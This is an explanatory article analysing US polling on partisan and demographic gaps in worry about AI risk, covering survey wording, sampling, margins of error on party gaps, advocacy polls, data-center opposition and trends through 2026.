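# Partisan and demographic divides in public worry about AI risk

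## How surveys measure worry about AI

American pollsters have asked the public about artificial intelligence (AI) for several years, and they usually break the answers down by party. The results have contributed to a dispute about whether Democrats and Republicans worry about AI alike, and whether that is changing. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, a report for the Associated Press, wrote that worries about AI "cross party lines". The title of an article from the polling firm YouGov, *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, suggests a divide. Both statements can be true, because the first describes the level of worry in a single poll from September 2026, while the second describes a change since 2023, on a different question, among people sorted by ideology instead of party.

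The partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer. If 60% of one party and 50% of the other say AI is moving too fast, the gap is 10 points. Polarization is the growth of that gap over time on the same question, so a single poll cannot show it, however wide the gap.

### The questions

In a much-cited question, Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan research organization, asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" or "equally concerned and excited". In June 2026, 52% said they were more concerned, 9% more excited and 37% equally both. The question measures how people's concern compares with their excitement, not how worried they are. Someone who is slightly uneasy and not at all excited would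 be counted as more concerned, while someone who is very worried but just as excited would be counted as equally both.

Other survey questions concern the pace of AI development. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in February 2026 how AI is advancing, 63% said "too quickly", 2% "too slowly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 16% "not sure". AP-NORC, a polling center that the Associated Press runs with the research organization NORC, asked a similar question in September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% said too fast, 8% said too slow and nearly everyone else said about right. The share saying AI is moving too fast was almost the same in both polls, but the AP-NORC results have no undecided group as large as Pew's. Quinnipiac University Poll, in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked what AI companies should do and offered four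 options. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

Survey questions about how serious AI's risks are don't define those risks. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports how many people call AI's risks "very serious". In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, a majority rated the risks for society as high, and respondents then explained their ratings in their own words. People who give high ratings may have ordinary harms in mind. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that about half of the public expects AI to erode creative thinking. Someone who expects this can call the risk high without thinking of disaster.

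Some surveys ask specifically about human extinction, and the answers are sensitive to wording. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked how concerned people were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Six months later, Quinnipiac asked about future AI systems that could potentially threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac's question described a less severe outcome (a threat rather than an end) and a less certain one ("could" rather than "will"). But Quinnipiac also polled after public warnings about rogue AI agents, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the wording from that of the news in the 28-point difference between the combined shares.

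YouGov's question is also ambiguous, since people may be concerned about extinction because they think it is likely or because it would be terrible even if unlikely. In a 2023 YouGov poll, possible causes of extinction ranked somewhat differently by concern than by likelihood. YouGov (2025) instead let people pick up to three likely causes, so they could leave out AI in favor of others, such as nuclear war (55%) and climate change (34%).

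Surveys also measure trust separately from worry. Pew asks how much confidence people have in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively", and in US companies to develop and use it "responsibly". In February 2026, 67% had little or no confidence in the government and 59% had little or none in the companies. Quinnipiac asks how much people trust the leaders of AI companies, and 74% answered not so much or not at all.

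The last group of questions measures support for rules. YouGov asks whether AI should be more or less regulated, on a five-step scale. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), people rate federal efforts at regulating AI so far as "too little", "too much" or about right, so their answers also reflect their view of the government's record. Quinnipiac includes a tradeoff in its question, and 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". AP-NORC asks how important it is for the government to keep AI under human control.

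A person's answers to these questions can seem contradictory but still be consistent. Someone may rate the risks as high but oppose federal rules because they distrust the government. Someone else may think extinction is a fantasy but want strict rules because of fraud or lost jobs. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who said his main worry about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own.

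Concern varied widely between harms in YouGov's spring 2026 poll, in which each respondent rated ten possible harms from a longer list. Among those who rated each harm, 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, 54% about the erosion of privacy, 45% about the replacement of jobs and 18% about the end of the human race. Only the extinction items, and to some degree those about losing control of AI, are about catastrophe. People also differ over the source of such a threat. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. A partisan gap on one of these questions is therefore weak evidence about the gap on another. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier surveys, likewise found that the balance of concern and optimism can vary between surveys and that many respondents have mixed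 feelings.

### The people who answer

Pew and AP-NORC use probability-based panels, in which the pollster chooses whom to invite. Pew mails letters to a random sample of households from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and invites the adult in each household with the next birthday. Those who agree then take surveys regularly. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 87% of the panelists sampled for the February survey answered, but the cumulative response rate was 3% after counting everyone who ignored the original letter or later dropped out. Random selection guards against people volunteering because a topic interests them, but those selected can still choose not to reply.

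An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, whom YouGov pays for their answers. The firm selects respondents who together resemble adult citizens, then weights them so that members of underrepresented groups count for more. For its July 2026 poll with *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) weighted by factors including age, race, education, past vote and the party that respondents had named around November 2024. Some surveys that don't use volunteer panels also weight by past vote, as AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) shows. Weighting by past vote keeps the two parties in proportion, but it can't correct for differences within a party between people who join web panels and people who don't. Such differences are plausible on a question about technology, and the published margin of error doesn't cover them.

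Surveys also differ in whom they interview. Pew and AP-NORC interview adults, while YouGov interviews adult citizens. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that favors regulation, polls likely voters from web panels. After weighting, 95% of its June 2026 sample reported voting in 2024. Voters tend to follow politics more closely than nonvoters, so if party leaders start to disagree about AI, a sample of likely voters might show a partisan divide sooner and would then overstate the divide among all adults.

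Surveys also differ in how they classify leaners, the independents who say they lean toward a party. In Pew's panel, 28% call themselves Republicans and 27% Democrats, while another 18% lean Republican and 22% lean Democratic. Pew counts leaners with the party, so its two party groups include about 95% of adults instead of 55%. AIPI asks independents which way they lean but keeps them in the independent column in its published tables. If leaners hold milder views than people who name a party outright, Pew's method will produce a smaller partisan gap than AIPI's from the same public. The size of a party group can even vary within one set of interviews. For a wave of 1,330 respondents in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) lists 115 independents on one question, and the center's later topline lists 162 for the same wave on another.

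### Wording and sponsors

Organizations with a stake in AI policy commission some of the polls and write the questions. In AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), 84% of respondents agreed with a statement that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. Respondents had to accept or reject the premise and the policy together, and in an agree-or-disagree format some people agree out of politeness or haste.

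In the same questionnaire, support for a temporary ban on building more powerful AI systems depended on the alternative offered. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% preferred the ban. When it was "regulatory guardrails", 21% did. The same 1,007 people answered both questions over the same two days. Either figure, cited alone as public support for a ban, reflects the choice that AIPI constructed.

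Slanted wording does less damage to comparisons between parties than it seems to, since it may push everyone in the same direction and leave the gap roughly unchanged. There are two exceptions. If nearly everyone agrees on a question, there is little room for a gap, so the question will suggest unity more or less by design. And wording that spells out arguments for and against, as in many of AIPI's questions, may remind people of what their own side says, for instance about red tape or competition with China.

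### How large a gap has to be

Weighting makes a survey less precise, because a sample in which some people count for much more than others behaves like a smaller one. The design effect is the factor by which the sample effectively shrinks. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), for example, the 127 respondents who had heard nothing at all about AI had an effective sample size of 97 and a margin of error of 10 points. A whole poll's design effect can be calculated from its sample size and margin of error.

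| Poll (2026) | Panel | Population | Interviews | Margin | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | Probability-based | Adults | 5,119 | ±1.6 | 1.4 |
| Labow (AP-NORC), September | Probability-based | Adults | 2,140 | ±2.9 | 1.9 |
| YouGov, March–April | Opt-in | Adult citizens | 1,099 | ±3.8 | 1.65 |
| AIPI, June | Opt-in web panels | Likely voters | 1,007 | ±4.2 | 1.85 |

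Those margins of error apply to the whole sample. The margin on a partisan gap is much larger, and pollsters seldom report it. For example, a hypothetical poll might have 1,000 respondents, including 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans, with a design effect of 1.85 and answers near 50%.

- Each party's 400 interviews are worth 400 / 1.85, or about 216.
- The standard error of one party's share is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 216), or 3.4 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, 6.7 points.
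- The gap is the difference between two shares, each with its own error. The errors combine as √(3.4² + 3.4²), or 4.8 points, for a margin of about 9.
- A change in the gap between two such polls involves four shares. Its standard error is √(4.8² + 4.8²), or 6.8 points, and its margin about 13.

A 5-point gap in this poll could reflect no true gap or one of 14 points. A 20-point gap is real, though its true size could be anything from 11 to 29 points. If the gap rises from 5 points in one poll to 15 in the next, chance alone could explain the change.

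Actual polls come close to this. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), a set of tables that split the answers by group, covers 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans, so the margin of error on the gap between the parties is about 10 points. YouGov's spring poll, with 362 Democrats and 309 Republicans, also has a margin of about 10 points. Pew's February survey has a much smaller margin, roughly 3 points, because it is five times as large and counts people who lean toward a party with that party.

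A small poll that finds "no significant difference" between the parties does not show that they agree, because distinguishing a 5-point gap from zero would take about 1,400 respondents per party at this design effect. A questionnaire with thirty items will also produce one or two gaps beyond the margin of error by chance, even if the parties hold identical views. Several independent polls that show a gap in the same direction are stronger evidence than any one of them.

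### Polarization and politicization

Politicization, as distinct from polarization, means that parties and politicians take opposed public positions on a subject, whether or not voters follow. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has pushed back against slowing AI development. A statement like that can act as a party cue, which supporters use to form an opinion, but it is not evidence that they have done so. Voters' opinions can also diverge without a party cue, for example if one side comes to distrust technology companies more.

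To detect polarization, the same pollster has to repeat the same question. Comparing Pew's partisan gap in 2023 with YouGov's in 2026 would mix real change with differences in wording, panel and the treatment of independents who lean toward a party, any of which could amount to several points. National totals can also hide polarization. When YouGov (2023) put its extinction question to 20,810 adults in April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned, and in spring 2026 the figure was 45%. Opinion may not have changed, or one party may have grown more worried while the other grew less worried. Even a repeated question can mislead, because people change parties. If worried voters move from one party to the other, the gap can grow without anyone thinking differently about AI.

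Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs* (2026) notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare and that most surveys are snapshots. Pew's item on concern and excitement has six waves since 2021, but the first was worded differently, and Pew added telephone interviews after June 2024. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) compares only two waves in its March trend tables, from April 2025 and March 2026. Pew's question about confidence in the government also has two waves, from August 2024 and February 2026, and a different party held the White House each time.

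## The case that worry about AI crosses party lines

The longest record of worry by party comes from Pew's question about whether people are more concerned or excited about AI in daily life. In 2021, 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. That share rose to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that the share was about 15 points higher among Republicans in 2021, implying a figure of roughly 46%. It rose to 59% in 2023 and fell to 50% in 2025.

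The gap therefore shrank from 13 points to 1 in two years. In a survey of 5,023 people, a 1-point gap is well within the margin of error, unlike a 13-point gap. Pew's change of wording after 2021 probably matters little, because the national share barely moved when the wording changed (37% in 2021, 38% in 2022) and both parties answered the same question each year.

Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Democrats worried about AI rose by 5 points and the share of Republicans fell by 9, bringing the two parties to the same level while the national total hardly changed. The shares may have settled there, or they may diverge again after June 2025 if each party keeps moving in the same direction. A Republican president also took office between the two surveys, which may have made some Republicans less worried about AI.

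A party split for June 2026 would help decide between these readings. But Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, which presents that month's survey, breaks the answers down by age and not by party. The national figure of 52% is as consistent with 52% in both parties as with 60% of Democrats and about 44% of Republicans.

### The AI Policy Institute's polls

The AI Policy Institute has made the most sustained case that Americans in both parties want AI regulated. Its *New Polling* describes the institute as a policy and research firm that educates the public and policymakers about the need for oversight, to "mitigate the catastrophic risks posed by superintelligence". The institute's sister organization, the AI Policy Network, campaigns for legislation. The two are close enough that Mark Beall, the network's president of government affairs, referred to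 the institute's surveys as "our polling" when he called for a law.

That release covered two polls of battleground voters from early 2026. In January the institute surveyed 2,830 likely voters in ten competitive House districts, and 81% preferred "regulatory guardrails" while 8% preferred no regulation. In February it surveyed 3,969 likely voters in eight states, and the split was 81% to 6%. Candidates in such close races would have had good reason to care about the answers.

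The fullest evidence comes from the national survey of June 2026. The AI Policy Institute concludes in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that "partisan differences are negligible". It reports that 86% of voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Given a choice between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 78% chose the standards and 8% no regulation.

The institute also states that the widest partisan gap in the study was 11 points, on export controls, but the full results AIPI published show several wider gaps.

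| Position in AIPI's June 2026 poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Safety standards over no regulation | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| Bill requiring safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Formal safety review (support or oppose) | 64% | 66% | 2 |
| Government testing for national security risks | 56% | 65% | 9 |
| Export controls | 61% | 72% | 11 |
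| Formal safety review over light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| No local data center over one without AI rules | 63% | 49% | 14 |
| No local data center over one with AI rules | 44% | 29% | 15 |
| Temporary ban over no regulation | 73% | 56% | 17 |

This poll's margin of error on gaps between the parties is wide, so the small gaps could be somewhat larger and the large ones smaller. Still, the parties are closest on testing and safety standards and furthest apart on stopping something from being built. Even so, 56% of Republicans preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation. The institute's conclusion that the gaps are "negligible" holds for the measures it favors but is too strong for the survey as a whole.

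The table contains two versions of a proposal for a formal safety review before release. Republican support was almost identical in both, at 66% and 64%, while Democratic support was 64% in one and 76% in the other. AIPI presented the version with less Democratic support as an executive order that White House officials were considering. The other version compared the review to the one for new drugs and offered light-touch oversight as the alternative. Some Democrats may have objected to a policy they associated with President Trump, of whom 94% of the Democrats in the sample disapproved. Democrats were also less supportive than Republicans of government testing for national security risks. If this explanation is right, part of the agreement comes from two partisan reactions that offset each other, because Democrats want stricter rules than Republicans do but hesitate to let this administration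 apply them.

The wording of some of the institute's questions favors regulation. The "no regulation" option puts all responsibility for illegal activity on the users of AI, while the other option describes standards that would keep AI from helping to create bioweapons or escaping human control. Few people in either party would pick the first. The off-switch question includes no argument against the switch and doesn't specify how it would work, so respondents could imagine anything from cutting a data center's power to revoking access to a model. The 5-point gaps on these two questions are therefore weak evidence of agreement.

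In its defense, the institute points out that it published every question in full and attached a counterargument to most policy proposals. It also had YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023 with the same target population, and reports that the results were close. This is some reassurance about the volunteers in its web panels, but it doesn't test whether the wording influenced the answers, since YouGov used the same wording.

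### Polls by other organizations

Pollsters who don't campaign for AI regulation provide better support. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,519 adults conducted for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025. In it, 85% of Democrats, 84% of Republicans and 87% of independents saw AI as risky for society. Those figures include everyone who chose the middle answer, "somewhat risky", so they exaggerate how worried people were. But the three groups still agree when only the top two answers on the scale are counted, which 49% of Democrats, 47% of Republicans and 50% of independents chose.

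The parties also gave similar answers about AI's benefits, with 27% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans choosing one of the top two answers. But 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans favored federal funding for AI research. The survey could therefore detect a party difference, which makes the lack of one on risk more convincing. The risk question was also plain, with no policy attached and no story about bioweapons. The survey's main weakness as evidence about current opinion is that Eom and colleagues finished their interviews before the political fights over AI in 2026.

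In the Vanderbilt Unity Poll of 1,032 adults in February 2026, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favored AI regulation, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*. With a sample of that size, the 5-point difference doesn't show that Republicans want regulation more, but it makes a large Democratic lead at the time unlikely. Support was far below the 78% that AIPI found for mandatory standards, which suggests that AIPI's wording raises support in both parties but doesn't create the agreement between them.

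In *Views of AI and data centers*, written for the progressive polling project Navigator Research, Cousens, Smith and Russell (2025) also described more AI regulation as one of the few proposals with similar support regardless of party. Tech Brew lists polls from the University of Maryland and the University of Massachusetts Amherst that found agreement too. These organizations have different funders, samples and questions, so a slant in any one of them can't explain the result.

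### Is AI unusual?

Tech Brew called the agreement a "rare consensus", which can be tested by comparing the party gap on AI with gaps on other subjects. In 2025, AP-NORC and the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC) asked how concerned people were about the environmental impact of several industries. AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) reports that 41% were very or extremely concerned about AI, compared with 29% for cryptocurrency, 29% for meat production and 23% for air travel. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about every industry, but EPIC found the smallest gap on AI, at 13 points.

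Partisan gaps on climate change itself are much wider. Labow (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*, reports that 92% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans believe climate change is happening, and that 68% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans think humans are the main cause. Compared with these gaps of 37 and 34 points, a 13-point gap is modest, and the gaps of 1 or 2 points in the Pew and Wisconsin surveys are tiny.

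The partisan gap in concern about AI's environmental impact roughly doubled within a year, to about 25 points, and AI no longer looks like an exception to party lines on this question. AP-NORC and EPIC repeated the question in July 2026, and Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* that about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned, up from about half. Among Republicans the figure was about 4 in 10, close to what the 2025 results imply. According to EPIC, AI was also the only industry in the comparison for which concern rose significantly. However, environmental harm is only one worry about AI, and it is the one most likely to follow party lines, since Democrats already worry more about the environment in general.

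Majority support in both parties is weak evidence that an issue is bipartisan. In the same poll, about 8 in 10 Democrats and 6 in 10 Republicans favored incentives for new renewable energy projects, yet few people would call climate policy bipartisan. The majorities AIPI found for safety standards therefore don't by themselves make AI unusual. The narrow partisan gaps on direct questions about concern and risk are stronger evidence that worry about AI crosses party lines.

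### Data centers

Data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, have made the technology a subject of local disputes. In the July poll, about 6 in 10 adults wanted to limit the number of new ones, including most Democrats and most Republicans. Majorities of both parties, about 8 in 10 Democrats and 56% of Republicans, also wanted data centers to use clean energy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to see benefits such as jobs and better infrastructure.

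Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst also found in August 2026 that 65% of adults opposed a data center in their community, including majorities of Democrats (76%), independents (67%) and Republicans (52%), according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). When asked to explain, 28% of respondents mentioned environmental damage and 15% mentioned harm to their quality of life, such as noise. Someone can object to a data center for these reasons without worrying about AI, just as they might object to a warehouse or a highway.

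Voters acted on these views in the November midterm elections, approving limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from its exit polls that large majorities opposed a data center in their community, nationally and in every Senate battleground. Most Republicans opposed one too, but those who did still voted mainly for Republican candidates, while most opponents overall voted for Democrats. For many Republicans, then, the objection mattered less than party when they chose a candidate.

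### Party advantage and salience

In September 2026, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reported for Navigator Research that many Americans trusted neither party to handle AI and data centers. That is roughly what we would expect if worry about AI belonged to neither party. Politicians had not divided neatly along party lines either. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted against a moratorium that would have restricted state regulation of AI. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley and Democratic Senator Chris Coons introduced a bill to protect employees of AI companies who report safety risks.

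After the midterms, there were signs of a Democratic advantage. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) describes a Hart Research poll in which Democrats led by 21 points among battleground voters on AI data centers. Climate Power, an advocacy group, publicized the result, and the question covered data centers, not AI in general. The result doesn't contradict Boudreau's finding, because one party can lead on a subject while many voters trust neither. Democrats also had reason to think the subject had helped them. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken hard-line positions against data centers. Other candidates tend to copy winners, and a party that campaigns on an issue gives its supporters cues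 about it.

Salience, or how much a subject matters to people compared with other subjects, affects how strong a conclusion the earlier agreement supports. In Boudreau's September survey, 16% named AI as a policy priority, more than double the share in December 2025 but far below the shares for the cost of living and jobs. Low salience can preserve agreement, because politicians gain little by fighting over a subject that few people base their vote on. Voters then form their opinions from other sources, such as their experience at work or their view of technology companies, neither of which is clearly tied to a party.

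The agreement between parties may be untested. Respondents give up nothing by telling a pollster that AI needs safety standards, and a Republican who does so may never have heard a Republican politician argue against them at length. AIPI adds counterarguments to its questions for this reason, but a sentence attributed to "critics" is a weak substitute for months of argument from a politician the respondent trusts.

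Data centers are the closest test so far of whether agreement between the parties survives when an issue becomes more salient. They were a major factor for over half of voters in the midterms, according to CBS News, and most Republicans still opposed having one nearby. This is good evidence that agreement can survive, at least when the drawbacks are local and visible. The parties differed much more in how strongly they felt, with a gap of 24 points in the Massachusetts survey. Safety standards for AI models have not been as prominent in an election, and support for them doesn't rest on noise and electricity bills, which might keep Republicans opposed to a data center whatever their party's leaders say. In AIPI's June poll, 75% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans expected AI to become a more important political issue, so support for those standards may soon be tested more severely than it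 has been in surveys.

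## The case that the parties are moving apart

Most of the surveys that found equal worry in the two parties date from 2025. In September 2026, two pollsters found wide gaps within days of each other. A YouGov poll for *The Economist* from September 18 to 21 found that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks "very serious", compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. If the margin of error on that 24-point gap is 10 points, as in YouGov's spring poll, the gap was at least 14 points. The figures cover only the strongest answer, and some of the other Republicans may have thought the risks fairly serious. Independents were closer to Democrats than to Republicans, so the gap may come as much from Republicans being unusually relaxed as from Democrats being unusually alarmed.

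In an AP-NORC poll a week later, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI is developing too quickly, Labow reports. With 2,140 respondents, the margin of error on the 22-point gap is about 6 points. The two pollsters recruit their panels differently, so neither one's method is likely to explain both results.

The AP-NORC poll also found that similar shares of both parties thought the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. According to *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, Republicans gave more importance than Democrats to economic growth and competition with countries like China, and Democrats gave more to minimizing environmental harm. The parties do agree on human control, but that agreement was easy to reach. About 8 in 10 adults called it highly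 important, which leaves little room for a gap, and respondents did not have to choose between human control and a lead over China.

### Questions asked more than once

None of this shows that the gap has grown. Only questions asked more than once can show that, and the best available are Pew's two about confidence and three of Annenberg's. In the table, a positive gap means Democrats were more likely to give the answer.

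| Answer | Period | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI (Pew Research Center) | 2024 to February 2026 | 54% → 74% | 70% → 61% | −16 → +13 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly (Pew Research Center) | 2024 to February 2026 | 59% → 65% | 60% → 53% | −1 → +12 |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Early spring to summer 2026 | 45% → 41% | 38% → 36% | +7 → +5 |
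| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Early spring to summer 2026 | 77% → 80% | 53% → 58% | +24 → +22 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Early spring to summer 2026 | 57% → 69% | 39% → 54% | +18 → +15 |

The most dramatic change is in the first row, where Democrats' lack of confidence in the government rose by 20 points between 2024 and 2026 while Republicans' fell by 9. Democrats replaced Republicans as the less confident party, but the gap between them narrowed slightly, which makes this row the easiest to misread.

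The question about companies is better evidence, although it measures trust rather than worry. The parties were one point apart in 2024 and 12 points apart in 2026, and the margin of error on that change is only about 4 points if the two surveys were of similar size. This is polarization in the strict sense, but the national total does not show it because it was 59% both times.

Republicans and Democrats have also moved apart in how they rate technology companies. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of the best-known companies in America, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Washington Times, 2026). Republicans' scores for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok also rose relative to Democrats' scores. In the same survey, 35% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the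 past year, so the newspaper's statement that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies is an overstatement.

The two waves of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) are the best test of whether the parties kept moving apart during 2026, because 93% of first-wave respondents also took part in the second. The gap between the parties narrowed by 2 or 3 points on all three questions. These changes are well within the margin of error, so the parties probably moved in the same direction, most visibly against data centers.

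This rules out a sudden split between March and June, but not a slow one. The gap on Pew's company question grew by 13 points in about 18 months, or roughly 3 points every four months. Annenberg's samples are too small to detect a change of that size. Annenberg also finished its interviews on July 19, two months before the September polls.

The Annenberg survey does support the case for a divide in the level of pessimism. Its two waves covered AI's likely impact on 13 areas of life, and Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect harm in every one. The gap ranged from 4 points on medical research to 21 on the environment, with 16 on jobs and 9 on children's safety online. Chance could explain a few of these gaps, but hardly 13 in the same direction.

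### Human extinction

There is less evidence on worry about catastrophe. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens whether they were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. Among Democrats, 46% were concerned, compared with 37% of Republicans. The margin of error on that 9-point gap is about 7 points. The question was about technology in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. The gap was also small for that survey. The gap on technology's effect on the environment was 36 points, and Republicans were more concerned than Democrats about its effect on moral values, by 75% to 63%.

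YouGov has also repeated its question about AI ending the human race, although the published comparison is by ideology, not party. In 2023, conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to be concerned, at 45% to 42%. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%, leaving a 17-point gap.

That is the most direct evidence that worry about AI catastrophe has polarized, and it suggests that liberals are the group that changed. The gap between the parties is probably smaller than the gap between liberals and conservatives, because many Democrats call themselves moderate or conservative. The makeup of the group that calls itself liberal may also have changed since 2023. The national share was no higher in spring 2026 than in 2023, which suggests that much of the rise among liberals came after the spring, when the news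 about AI became more alarming. If so, the rise is too recent to know whether it will last.

A Politico poll from the same month found a smaller difference. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Equal shares of the two groups were almost certain of it. Politico asked about likelihood and YouGov about concern, and Harris voters are not the same group as liberals, so the results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that the two sides differ more in how much the danger troubles them than in whether they think it exists.

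### Distrust of the president's party

The simplest explanation for the partisan gaps is that people distrust a government run by the other party. This fits Pew's question about the government almost perfectly, since Joe Biden was president during the first wave and Donald Trump during the second. The same pattern appears in questions unrelated to AI policy. YouGov found in its technology survey that 50% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats trusted the US government to use technology responsibly, with gaps of 30 points on the military and 26 on law enforcement. Pew's result on government regulation is therefore better evidence of what people think of the Trump administration than of what they think of AI.

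Distrust of the government could still increase worry, because a dangerous technology is more frightening if the people responsible for controlling it seem incompetent or uninterested. Engagious (2026), which tested arguments about AI on liberals and conservatives, reports that liberals were receptive to specific safety measures, but some expected companies to flout the rules or the government to enforce them badly.

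A new president doesn't change who owns AI companies, so the change of president alone doesn't explain the growing gap on Pew's company question. Democrats may have come to associate the AI industry with Trump. Anthropic offers a possible test because early in 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, after it refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Washington Times reports that Anthropic's score in the Axios Harris poll differed by only 1 point between the parties, a smaller gap than OpenAI's. This fits the explanation, but 2026 was Anthropic's first year in the ranking, so there is no earlier gap to compare it with.

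If the presidency is the main cause, the gap should have jumped around the time Trump took office and then stayed roughly level, and it should shrink or reverse under a Democratic president. The gaps Annenberg measured were stable in 2026, which fits that prediction. The change in liberals' views on extinction fits less well if most of that change came more than a year into Trump's term.

### Party cues

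A second explanation is that voters are learning from politicians what to think about AI. This would move the parties apart only if politicians disagreed in public, and they mostly agreed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) polled voters in June, September and November 2025 and found bipartisan opposition to blocking such laws.

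Trump then acted without Congress, and by January 2026 he had signed an executive order restricting state AI laws. After the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, told respondents about the order, 57% said states should be able to pass their own laws and 24% said they should not. The order against Anthropic came early in the year. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading US AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Landymore reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea, but Trump resisted it because he feared China would gain an advantage.

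This is lopsided politicization. It consists mainly of one president's decisions, which don't show congressional Republicans and Democrats taking opposite sides. Republicans who like Musk also heard him endorse a slowdown that Trump opposed.

Trump's voters have not simply adopted his position. Politico's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (May 2026) reported that only 13% of them wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, while about three in four wanted strict regulation or broad principles for companies. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, found that 73% of Republicans gave priority to safety in AI and 18% to innovation, compared with 80% and 10% of Democrats. Its published results don't name the pollster.

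Many Republicans may not have noticed the cue. In the same poll, 42% of them thought Trump put innovation first, 28% thought he put safety first and the rest were unsure. While 77% approved of his performance as president, only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42% had no opinion on it. Democrats were more likely to have an opinion, and 86% disapproved. If Trump's statements are having an effect, it could be mainly on his opponents, who may see his enthusiasm for AI as a reason to worry about it. That would also fit the rise in concern among liberals and the lack of change among conservatives.

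Neither party has a clear lead on AI, so voters who don't know which party they agree with can't easily take their views from one. In July 2026, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans more and 39% neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican advantage in a New York Times/Siena poll from September 2026.

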